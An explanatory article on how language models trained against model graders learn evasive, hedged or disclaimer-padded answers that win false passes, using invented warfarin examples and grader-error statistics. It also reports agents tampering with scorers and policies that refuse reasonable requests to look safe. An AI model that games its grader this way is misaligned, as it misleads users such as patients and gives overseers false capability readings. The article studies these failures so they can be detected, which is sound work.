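# Evasive answers that pass model-based graders, and the false capability gains they produce

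## How one language model grades another during training

Many developers now train language models on scores that a second language model assigns. The second model is the grader (also called a judge or verifier in papers), and the model in training is the policy. The grader scores each of the policy's answers, often against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria for one prompt. Training then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

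A policy trained this way can learn to give evasive answers, which appear to respond to the question but avoid committing to the claim it calls for. When the grader passes these answers, the policy's score rises without any gain in capability, and a developer who looks only at the score will mistake the rise for progress. Passing an evasive answer is one kind of grader error, and much of the measured evidence concerns grader errors in general.

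### Why a model does the grading

The training discussed here is reinforcement learning, which needs a number, called the reward, for every answer. For some tasks a short program can supply it, by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one or by running tests on code. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, lists medicine, science and instruction following as areas without such a simple check, because the quality of an open-ended answer there depends on correctness, completeness, relevance and safety all at once.

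A patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The answer is generally no, because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to grading tools that the company is now withdrawing, describes a string check that returns 1 if an answer contains a given piece of text and 0 if it does not. This works when the answer is the name of a city, but a check for "no" would also pass "ibuprofen is no problem". The guide recommends using a language model to judge rich, open-ended answers.

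A model grader needs something to grade against, which can be a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is a single answer that the developer already trusts, and the grader judges how closely the new answer matches it. OpenAI's sample instructions give 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer somewhat similar in meaning and 0 for anything else. A rubric lists properties that a good answer should have, and the grader judges each one separately, so two answers with almost no wording in common can both earn full marks. Rubrics can also be built from reference answers. The rubrics in the Scale AI study came from RubricHub, a collection of criteria generated automatically from reference responses, whereas physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations.

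*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes another advantage of rubrics. Older training on human preferences produces one opaque score per answer, while a rubric breaks the score into criteria that people can read and audit. This helps developers find out why an answer scored well, but it doesn't guarantee that the grader read the answer correctly.

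### From a prompt to a reward

During training in the Scale AI study, the policy saw only the user's message, and only the grader saw the rubric. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it answers the same question differently each time. The policy produced 16 answers per prompt. The example below uses four, which is enough to follow the arithmetic, and its answers and rubric are illustrative.

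- **Full:** "No. Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has agreed to it, because together they raise your risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is the usual choice."
- **Curt:** "No, not unless your doctor has agreed to it."
- **Vague:** "Pain relief needs care when you take warfarin, because medicines can affect one another. Whether ibuprofen suits you depends on several individual factors, so it is worth weighing the options."
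- **Wrong:** "Yes, ibuprofen is safe with warfarin as long as you take it with food."

The grader receives the question, an answer and the rubric. In the template that Mahmoud and colleagues print, it judges all the criteria in one call and returns a short explanation and a verdict of "met" or "not met" for each. An answer must satisfy every part of a criterion to meet it, but it does not have to include every item in a list introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. The grader marks these "met" when the answer has the fault, so a good answer should get "not met".

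With correct marks, the four answers fare as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Full | Curt | Vague | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient not to take ibuprofen without the doctor's agreement | +5 | met | met | not met | not met |
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +2 | met | not met | not met | not met |
| Names paracetamol (acetaminophen) as the usual alternative | +1 | met | not met | not met | not met |
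| States that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | −2 | not met | not met | not met | met |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.7** | **0.2** | **0.0** |

The last row follows from the formula in the Scale AI study. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader marks the criterion met and 0 if not. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

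The first sum adds the weights of the desirable properties that the answer has, and the second adds the weights of the faults that it avoids. Dividing by the total weight, here 10, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The curt answer gets 5 for its instruction and 2 for not calling the combination safe, so it scores 0.7. The vague answer's 0.2 comes entirely from the fault it avoided, which suggests that the formula can reward an answer for saying little.

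The second sum had no effect in the Scale AI experiments because every weight in the datasets was positive. The reward was therefore the weighted share of criteria that the grader marked as met.

### From a reward to an update

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself, since some questions are easy and some are hard. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and that the Scale AI study uses, deals with this by comparing each answer with the others that the policy sampled for the same prompt. In its standard form it takes the answer's reward $R_j$, subtracts the group's mean $\bar{R}$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

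$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

The result is the answer's advantage. The four rewards above have a mean of 0.475 and a standard deviation of about 0.40, so the full answer has an advantage of +1.33, the curt one +0.57, the vague one −0.69 and the wrong one −1.20.

The update then changes the policy's parameters to raise the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lower it in answers with a negative one. GRPO limits how much any one update can gain by shifting these probabilities, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a fixed reference copy of the model. Because the advantage applies to the whole answer, a sentence that earned the reward and a sentence that added nothing to it are reinforced equally. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes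 only the drift penalty to the update.

This cycle of sampling, grading and updating repeats over thousands of prompts. The medical training set in the Scale AI study contained 12,519 prompts, and training went through the set five times.

### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the grader mistakes the vague answer's talk of "care" for an instruction not to take ibuprofen, and marks the first criterion as met. This is a false pass, which means that an answer passes, or a criterion is marked "met", when the answer did not satisfy the requirement. This one mistake raises the vague answer's reward from 0.2 to 0.7, and because GRPO compares the answers' rewards with each other, every other answer's advantage changes too.

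| Answer | Reward, correct marks | Advantage | Reward, one false pass | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | +1.33 | 1.0 | +1.09 |
| Curt | 0.7 | +0.57 | 0.7 | +0.27 |
| Vague | 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.7 | +0.27 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | −1.20 | 0.0 | −1.63 |

Because of a single wrong mark, the update would now make the vague answer more likely instead of less likely, and would favour it exactly as strongly as the curt answer, which told the patient what to do.

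Graders vary widely in how often they wrongly mark a criterion as met. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate graders on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts and compared their marks with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini marked a criterion as met against the panel's verdict in 10.3% of medical judgements and 19.8% of science judgements. The figures were 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, and 37.1% and 31.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These are shares of all judgements; as shares of the criteria that the panel rejected, they would be higher. The panel can also be wrong, and the study did not separate false passes caused by evasive wording from other false passes. Weak graders stay in use partly because of cost, since GPT-OSS-120B is substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini.

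Training that exploits errors like these produces reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. The model need not intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scored well. Even a grader that applies its rubric faithfully does not fully prevent reward hacking, since the rubric may leave out something that matters. Reward hacking still occurs. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a December 2026 comparison of 20 models, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while those running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The test looked for acts such as tampering with a scorer and did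 not measure evasive wording.

Unlike a hacked score, a capability gain is a real increase in how often the model can do the task, not just in how often the grader passes it. Suppose that before training, the policy answers the warfarin question clearly and correctly in 4 of 16 samples, and the grader passes only those 4. After training, the policy still gives 4 clear and correct answers, but the grader also passes 6 vague ones. The pass rate has risen from 25% to 62.5%, but the capability gain is zero. Detecting this requires a second, more trusted measure. OpenAI recommends comparing the grader's scores with scores from human experts, because a model that has hacked its grader will score highly with the grader and poorly with the experts.

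### Evasion, abstention, uncertainty and length

An answer can withhold something, or take a long time to reach its point, without being evasive. The four answers below respond to the same warfarin question, and each is shown with the reward it would get if the grader marked it correctly under the rubric above.

| Kind of answer | Sample | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive answer | "Pain relief needs care when you take warfarin, because medicines can affect one another. Whether ibuprofen suits you depends on several individual factors, so it is worth weighing the options." | 0.2 |
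| Abstention | "I don't know whether you can take ibuprofen with warfarin. A pharmacist can tell you." | 0.2 |
| Justified uncertainty | "Don't take it unless your doctor has agreed, because the two together raise the risk of bleeding. How much one tablet would raise yours I can't say without knowing your age, your latest clotting test and whether you have had a stomach ulcer." | 0.9 |
| Mere length | "Warfarin prevents clots, and people take it for several heart and vein conditions. Ibuprofen belongs to a large family of painkillers that also reduce swelling, and it is a common choice for sore knees. In your case, though, don't take it unless your doctor has agreed, because the two together raise the risk of bleeding." | 0.9 |

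A useful check is whether the answer could turn out to be false. The evasive answer would be just as true if ibuprofen and warfarin were safe to take together, so the patient learns nothing about this combination and may not notice. In an abstention, the model openly states that it does not know or that the evidence does not settle the question. The patient still learns nothing about ibuprofen, but knows this and can ask someone else. The rubric has no criterion for that difference and gives both answers 0.2.

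An answer with justified uncertainty states what the evidence supports and expresses doubt only about what is still open. The sample answer gives a firm instruction but no figure for a risk that depends on facts the patient has not supplied. The words "it depends" could appear in this answer as easily as in the evasive one, so counting hedging words cannot separate them. An answer is evasive when it is noncommittal on a point where the evidence would have supported a definite answer.

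Growth in length alone does not show that a policy has become evasive, though longer answers may be worse for other reasons. The last sample wastes the patient's time, but it gives an instruction the patient can act on. In the Scale AI study's medical runs, answers grew to about 4.1 times their original length under the weak grader and 2.8 times under the strong one, whose scores stayed close to the reference panel's.

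## How evasive wording earns a pass from the grader

A grader can catch a false statement by comparing it with a rubric or a reference answer. An evasive answer may contain no false statement, and it passes when the grader wrongly accepts something close to the required claim in its place. Several kinds of wording make this error more likely. The invented sample answers below respond either to the warfarin question and its rubric or to a shorter question, "Which vitamin do doctors give to reverse the effect of warfarin?", whose reference answer is vitamin K.

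### Five forms of evasive wording

An answer can leave the required claim for the grader to fill in. The warfarin rubric awards two points for stating that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. An answer might read, "Warfarin slows clotting, so doctors like to know before a patient adds ibuprofen." The grader can infer the bleeding risk from its medical knowledge and may credit the answer as if it had stated that risk. But the answer never mentions bleeding, and a patient who hasn't heard of the interaction could think doctors only want the information for their records.

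Other answers stay on the topic without making the precise claim. One might say, "The interaction between warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers is well documented, and it deserves attention when you plan treatment for your knee." This contains much of the vocabulary of a good answer but doesn't tell the patient whether to take the tablet. A grader that checks only whether the answer discusses the interaction will pass it.

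A list can include the right answer without choosing it. For example, a policy might answer the vitamin question with "Vitamins C, E and K can all change how warfarin works." If the policy can only guess among these three, naming one at random would be right a third of the time, but listing all three would always include the correct answer, vitamin K. If the grader only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the text, switching from guessing to listing would raise the pass rate on such questions from 33% to 100% without making the policy any better at identifying which vitamin doctors use.

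A response can include the reference answer but hedge it, as in "Many people would say vitamin K, but sources differ and I'd want to check." This doubt is honest if the policy is unreliable on the question, but it becomes evasive when the policy also hedges answers it almost always gets right. Readers then cannot tell which answers are reliable.

Finally, a statement can be broad enough to cover every outcome. "Some people take ibuprofen with warfarin without trouble, while others run into serious problems" is true whatever the right advice is. A grader looking for a warning can find one in the second half, but it could also have found support in the first half if the rubric had required the opposite claim, that ibuprofen is generally safe.

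### The grader errors behind these passes

The best evidence on how graders go wrong comes from the Scale AI study. Mahmoud and colleagues collected the cases in which a training grader newly credited a criterion that all three members of the reference panel rejected. Their two training runs in medicine and two in science produced 53,447 such cases, which fall into three categories of similar size.

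| Grader error | Share of cases | What the grader did | Evasive wording it could let through (an inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | Passed an answer that satisfied only some of the required parts | An answer that covers the safe part and skips the part that commits |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | Credited a claim, or a reason for it, that the answer never stated | Implied claims, and broad statements that the grader reads as the right one |
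| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact claim | On-topic answers without the claim, and lists of candidates |

The last column is an inference because the study did not look for evasive wording. To build the categories, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each criterion, the training grader's explanation for marking it met, and the panel members' explanations for rejecting it. GPT-5.4 then wrote one sentence describing the structural requirement the grader had failed to enforce, leaving out medical and scientific content. The researchers clustered these sentences into the three categories, each with two subtypes, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, sorted every sentence into one of them.

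This procedure sorts errors by what the grader overlooked, and it reveals little about the answers. According to the researchers' description, GPT-5.4 did not receive the policy's answer. An answer that names only two of three symptoms because the policy can't name the third would produce the same error as one that deliberately avoids the third. GPT-5.4 was also on the reference panel, so it was partly explaining why graders had disagreed with its own verdicts.

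Within the category of implicit content, 17.9% of all cases involved a claim that the grader inferred from context, as happens when an evasive answer only implies the claim. The other 16.6% involved answers that committed to the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. Within imprecise matching, the grader checked only for the broad topic in 21.1% of all cases, the larger subtype. Inferred claims and topic matches are the two subtypes closest to evasive wording, and together they make up 39.0% of the errors. Evasive answers could have caused a much smaller share.

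It could also be somewhat higher, because an evasive answer can pass by meeting only part of a compound criterion. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to advise against ibuprofen and explain the bleeding risk. The invented answer "Ibuprofen affects the platelets that help blood to clot, which can make bleeding more likely" gives the explanation but not the advice. Cases in which the grader accepts one of two required elements account for 32.9% of the total, more than any other subtype. They are frequent even though the grading template has a rule against partial credit, and the template has no similar rule about content that an answer only implies.

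The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, and its wrong credits became more common as training went on. But the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both graders, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors reflect basic limits of grading against a rubric rather than the weaknesses of one model. That is plausible, but both graders used the same rubrics and template, and the same model described all their mistakes. The stable proportions may partly reflect how the criteria were written. Either way, a developer who switches to a stronger grader should expect fewer wrong credits of much the same kinds.

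This taxonomy has no category for a correct answer surrounded by a hedge. Such an answer still contains the correct claim, so a panel has little reason to reject it. A grading prompt that addresses hedges directly helps show how graders treat them.

### A grading rule that permits hedging

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer. A model grader compares each response with the reference answer, called the "gold target", and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader's prompt explicitly lets a response hedge or guess, as long as it includes the whole reference answer and adds nothing false or contradictory.

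This is a sensible rule for a test of knowledge. A model that replies "I think it's vitamin K" has shown that it can retrieve the fact. If the grader marked it down for "I think", a developer who trained on the scores would teach the model to sound certain. Under the prompt, an answer that names the wrong person is still incorrect if it adds that it isn't sure. An answer that lists rival candidates is also incorrect. For a question about Barack Obama's two daughters, an answer that offers three possible pairs of names counts as incorrect even though one pair is right.

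The examples in the prompt are less consistent about answers that are incomplete or approximate.

| Reference answer | Committed answer | Grade | Hedged or vague answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha | Malia and Sasha | Correct | Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but the model isn't sure | Correct |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia | Incorrect | One is Malia, and the model isn't sure about the other | Not attempted |
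| 120k citations | 100k | Incorrect | Around 100k | Not attempted |

In the last two rows, softer wording changes the grade from "incorrect" to "not attempted". Whether this matters depends on how a developer turns grades into scores. If only correct answers earn points, both grades are worth zero. Wei and colleagues also describe a score in which a correct answer earns 1 point, one marked "not attempted" earns 0 and an incorrect one loses $p$ points. With $p = 9$, replying "around 100k" instead of "100k" avoids a nine-point loss.

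The penalty usefully discourages low-confidence guesses. A model that is right with probability $q$ expects $q - (1-q)p$ points from a committed answer, which is above zero only when $q > p/(1+p)$, or 90% when $p = 9$. Below that level, the best policy is not to attempt the question. But this score, like the warfarin rubric, gives zero to both an open "I don't know" and a vague answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a factuality benchmark that uses an adapted version of the scheme, similarly explains that guessing is the best strategy for plain accuracy, while a score that counts accuracy only on attempted questions encourages models to hold back. Its "hedging rate" is the share of answers graded as not attempted and doesn't measure hedged wording.

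The rule can let evasive answers pass in two ways. First, a correct answer gets the same grade with or without a hedge, so training on these grades doesn't discourage the policy from hedging every answer, even to questions it reliably gets right. Second, an answer can "include" the reference answer, as the rule requires, without giving it as the answer. For example, "Vitamins C, E and K can all change how warfarin works" mentions vitamin K and doesn't contradict it. A careful grader would return "not attempted", because the sentence doesn't identify the vitamin that doctors give, but a hasty one could find the reference answer and no contradiction, and return "correct".

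Wei and colleagues did not formally study how often their grader makes such mistakes, but they read 300 graded answers by hand, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. They also had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader rejected 56 of those answers. The researchers found that 15 of the rejections were wrong, which suggests that the grader was sometimes too strict. They assumed that it had not wrongly accepted any of the other 944. These results are reassuring about ordinary answers to short questions, but they give little evidence of how well the grader would judge answers from a policy that has had thousands of chances to learn what it accepts.

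Developers now train against this prompt. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the SimpleQA template with GPT-4o as the training grader on 10,000 factual questions, giving a reward of 1 for "correct" and 0 for anything else. With their method, the policy's SimpleQA score rose from 18.9% to 28.3%. The same version of GPT-4o graded the benchmark with the same template, so any false passes the policy had learned to obtain would also have raised its score. The researchers warn that less capable graders may accept overlong wrong answers and so cause reward hacking. They did not measure how often this happened, or whether the policy's answers became more hedged.

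Small changes in the grader's prompt can close or widen these openings. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) still used the original wording on hedges in July 2026. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, uses a shorter prompt that assigns "not attempted" to any answer "too vague to make a factual claim". This nearly describes the problem, though the grader still has to recognise vagueness. FACTS adds a fourth grade, "unknown", so that a grader unsure whether an answer agrees with the reference doesn't have to pass or fail it. Its developers found that this improved grading accuracy.

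The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is much more lenient. An answer is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference answer, and the grader should ignore explanations and linguistic cues. Separating correctness from tone makes sense in research on how models express confidence. But the same wording would be risky in a training reward, because "implies" admits an answer that never states the claim and "covers" arguably admits the list of three vitamins.

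### Satisfying the words of a criterion

In the examples so far, the grader credits something that the criterion, properly read, does not allow. An answer can also satisfy the literal wording of a criterion and still defeat its purpose. Shan and Shao call this linguistic reward hacking in their survey of rubric-based training. They attribute it to criteria written in ordinary language, which are ambiguous, because a word like "helpful" means different things to different users, and underspecified, because they usually state what the grader should assess but not how. They report that even with written descriptions for each level of performance, graders' scores agree only moderately with human judgements, with a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.3 to 0.4.

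The survey distinguishes three types. In verbosity exploitation, a policy writes long answers with little substance because length looks like completeness. In criterion bleeding, it raises its score on one criterion but does worse on another, for example by refusing reasonable requests in order to look safe. In surface pattern matching, it repeats the rubric's language without meeting the rubric's requirements, as when it writes "I have ensured safety" but does nothing to ensure it.

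Of the ways to game a grader, surface pattern matching is the most similar to evasive wording. For example, an answer to a patient who asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin might read, "This answer takes full account of the bleeding risks of combining medicines." It repeats the criterion's wording without giving the patient any definite advice about ibuprofen. Refusals that exploit a safety criterion also avoid commitment, but they are easier to find because they do so openly.

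Shan and Shao present linguistic reward hacking as their own synthesis of the literature, separate from findings they consider established, such as graders' sensitivity to prompt wording. Their account is useful for classifying failures but does not show how often any of them occurs. It also covers two problems that need different remedies. If an empty answer meets the criterion as written, the rubric is at fault and a better grader won't help. The 53,447 cases from the Scale AI study are different because the panel read the same criteria and concluded that the answers had not met them.

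Researchers had encountered evasive answers before rubric-based training became common. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "I have no comment" to every question. They therefore scored informativeness separately and counted that reply as uninformative. If a grader gives only a single mark for the absence of errors, evasive answers can pass.

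In the other precedent, evasion emerged from training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an earlier assistant had often given evasive replies to harmful requests because raters had rewarded such replies. The raters were people, and many of the replies were open refusals, so the case differs from a vague answer that passes a model grader. But it does show that a policy can learn to evade because evasion scored well, even if nobody asked for it. Shan and Shao cite the same paper for a related effect, in which too much optimization led to boilerplate language.

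### Graders that mark down doubt

Some evidence points the other way. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of whether graders change their verdicts when an answer sounds more or less certain. The researchers took answers that people had already judged right or wrong and used GPT-4o to add phrases of certainty, such as "very confidently", or doubt, such as "I'm not sure". Human annotators checked the results. The correctness of each answer stayed the same, so an ideal grader would have given every version of it the same verdict.

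All five graders in the study, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, were sensitive to these phrases. Most of them marked answers down for phrases of either kind, with larger penalties for phrases expressing doubt. The table shows how two of the graders scored GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong. The pass rates for wrong answers are 100% minus the grader's accuracy on them.

| Grader | Right answers passed, plain | Right answers passed, with doubt | Wrong answers passed, plain | Wrong answers passed, with doubt |
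|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |

The smaller grader passed only half as many right answers once they contained an expression of doubt. It also passed far fewer wrong ones, but this doesn't show better judgement, because the facts in the answers had not changed. The larger grader reacted much less, and the researchers found across their experiments that the effect shrinks as models grow. With the 70B grader, adding doubt changed about 11% of the wrong answers from a pass to a fail and about 3% from a fail to a pass.

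These figures show that a policy can also appear more capable just by no longer expressing doubt. Suppose a policy answers half its questions correctly and expresses doubt every time. By the rates in the table, the 8B grader would pass about 30% of its answers. If the policy stopped expressing doubt but answered no more questions correctly, the pass rate would rise to about 74%. With the 70B grader, it would rise from about 58% to 63%.

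People judged the answers by correctness and showed no such bias. When the researchers added phrases of doubt to a stronger model's answers, the model graders switched their preference to a weaker model's answer in over 30% of cases. These graders are from 2023 and 2024. Current ones may well be less sensitive, but weak graders are still used because they cost less.

This bias against doubt doesn't necessarily protect against evasive answers. EMBER added doubt to answers that still made a definite claim, whereas an evasive answer may contain neither doubt nor a claim. "Pain relief needs care when you take warfarin", for example, expresses no doubt. A grader can therefore be too harsh on uncertain phrasing and still be too lenient about missing content. The 8B model passed more than half of the wrong answers in the plain condition, which shows how lenient such a grader can be.

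Which tendency dominates should depend mainly on whether the answer makes the claim. If it does but adds "I'm not sure", the more likely error is an undeserved fail, especially from a small grader whose prompt has no rule about hedging. A rule like SimpleQA's, which tells the grader to disregard the doubt, ought to reduce this error. If the answer never makes the claim but stays on topic and sounds confident, a false pass is more likely, especially when the criterion has several parts or the grader can easily infer what is missing. The grade is harder to predict when an answer omits the claim and also expresses doubt. The EMBER results suggest that the doubt would make a pass less likely, but EMBER did not test such answers.

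A grader that both penalises open doubt and credits implied content could train the policy to be vague in a confident tone. Two more invented answers to the warfarin question show how. The first is "I'm not certain, but ibuprofen probably raises your risk of bleeding, so don't take it until you've asked your doctor", and the second is "Pain relief always needs care with warfarin, and the interaction is well documented." Only the first tells the patient what to do and why, but the grader could still score the second higher.

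## How a rubric can reward saying little

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still give an evasive answer a respectable score, because the rubric and scoring formula can give some points to an answer that makes no claims.

### Credit for avoided faults

The earlier warfarin rubric gave the vague answer 0.2 because the answer did not call the combination safe. Heavier penalties make this credit larger. The invented rubric below applies heavier penalties to the same question. Naproxen is in the same family of painkillers as ibuprofen and also raises the risk of bleeding, so recommending it is a serious fault.

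| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the patient not to take ibuprofen without the doctor's agreement | +5 |
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +3 |
| Recommends naproxen as a safe substitute | −4 |
| Tells the patient to skip a dose of warfarin | −4 |

Under the formula that Mahmoud and colleagues give, an empty answer oddly gets half marks. It has neither of the desirable properties, but it earns 8 of 16 points (0.50) for avoiding both faults. The answer "Don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor has agreed. Naproxen is a safe substitute." earns 9 of 16 (0.56), with 5 points for the instruction about ibuprofen and 4 for leaving the warfarin dose alone. That low mark is fair because the answer includes a dangerous suggestion.

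HealthBench's scoring gives no credit for avoiding faults. It adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the positive points available, which total 8 here. The empty answer scores 0, and the answer that recommends naproxen scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

| Answer | Net points | Credit for avoided faults | HealthBench scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, or evasive without a fault | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
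| Gives the instruction, recommends naproxen | 1 | 0.56 | 0.125 |
| States the bleeding risk, recommends naproxen | −1 | 0.44 | −0.125 |
| Gives the instruction only | 5 | 0.81 | 0.625 |
| Gives the instruction and the bleeding risk | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accounts of HealthBench differ on how it handles negative scores, which matters in training. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises a negative score to zero for each answer, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets a single conversation score below zero.

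Whether an empty answer gets half marks also depends on how the rubric's author words the faults. Both faults above are things an answer does, but a fault can also be an omission, such as "fails to give the user accurate information", an example in the grading template that Mahmoud and colleagues used. An empty answer would have that fault and lose the credit. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) also credits avoided faults, but its prompt includes an instruction to count a fault as present if the response leaves out something the criterion requires.

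### What each formula teaches the policy

The two formulas look very different, but they rank the answers to any one prompt in the same order. Let $P$ be the total of the positive weights, $N$ the total size of the negative weights and $H$ the HealthBench score before any clipping. The score with credit for avoided faults is then

$$R = \frac{P}{P+N}\,H + \frac{N}{P+N}$$

For the rubric above, $R = 0.5H + 0.5$. Both the added 0.5 and the halving cancel out when GRPO converts rewards into advantages. Each answer therefore gets the same advantage from $R$ as it would from $H$ alone, so the half marks for silence do not by themselves push the policy towards silence.

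A policy learns to say little when its attempts to answer score worse. Suppose it samples three answers that recommend naproxen and earn no positive points, and a fourth that is evasive. Under both formulas the evasive answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58, so the update makes the evasive answer more likely. As with SimpleQA's penalty for wrong answers, an attempt scores better on average than an evasive answer only above a certain success rate. If an attempt earns 5 points with probability $q$ and otherwise loses 4 points for one fault, its expected net points are $5q - 4(1-q)$, which is above zero only when $q$ exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. Below that rate, an open "I don't know" and a vague answer score equally well, and both score better on average than an attempt.

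If the scorer instead clips negative scores to zero, the three naproxen answers and the evasive one all score 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group about which is better. An attempt can then score higher than saying nothing but never lower, so guessing always scores better on average. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric-based training in medicine and three other domains, used a clipped reward.

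The formulas also stop being equivalent when a developer adds a fixed penalty. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.1 from the reward of any answer above a certain length, and the answer that recommends naproxen exceeds that length. With credit for avoided faults, its reward falls from 0.56 to 0.46, below the 0.50 for silence. With HealthBench scoring, it falls from 0.125 to 0.025, still above the zero for silence. Crediting avoided faults halves the differences between answers to this prompt, so the same penalty is twice as large relative to those differences.

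Reported averages can mislead too. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench answers from their untrained model both ways, and got 0.212 with the original formula and 0.474 with credit for avoided faults.

The Scale AI training data had no negative weights, so a response could not earn credit for silence through the formula's second sum. It could still earn some, on a smaller scale, from prohibitions written as positive criteria, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria." An empty answer meets that criterion. The grading prompt in *RuACT* (2026) gives an explicit example of the same logic, in which the response "Apples are red" satisfies the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". Switching to HealthBench's formula would not remove this credit, because these criteria carry positive points.

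### Points for topics and disclaimers

Most rubric points reward an answer for containing something. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what the grader has to check. Presence criteria, which reward the answer for including a fact, a topic, a disclaimer or a feature of style, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require the answer to be free of errors or certain undesirable content, made up 8.6%, and the remaining items fitted neither group. In HealthBench's rubrics, the corresponding shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

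The next table shows how often answers met each kind of criterion before and after training in medicine with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
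| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| Absence of undesirable content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |

Disclaimers and topic mentions rose the most, and an answer can include both without committing to a claim. One disclaimer criterion requires the response to advise the user "to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action", which a stock sentence at the end of every answer will satisfy. A topic criterion may require only that the response "discusses treatment options" for a condition. Here is an invented answer to the warfarin question: "Pain relief and blood thinners can interact, and there are several options to consider. Always consult a healthcare provider before taking any medicine." A grader could correctly credit it with discussing the interaction, recommending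 professional advice and using plain language, even though it omits the fact that ibuprofen raises the patient's risk of bleeding.

If a single rubric had the average weights in the table, an answer that met every topic, disclaimer, style and absence criterion would score about 0.32 without making a specific claim. The untrained model's actual answers averaged 0.29. For HealthBench, the same calculation, with credit for avoided faults, gives about 0.54, which equals the trained model's average. These are upper limits, because few answers would meet all those criteria and some can only be met with real substance. Advice to see a doctor can also be the most important part of an answer, as in an emergency.

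However, specific assertions contributed nearly half of the total gain from training when each change is multiplied by its weight. Disclaimers and topic mentions contributed a little over a quarter, although they carried less than 12% of the weight. The policy gained easy points, but it also made more of the claims that the rubric required.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests more directly what raises the reward. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Adding the name of a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, but naming only the topic changed it by −0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Topic mentions may therefore be easy to add but have little effect on the reward, which fits their 3.3% share of the weight in the table above.

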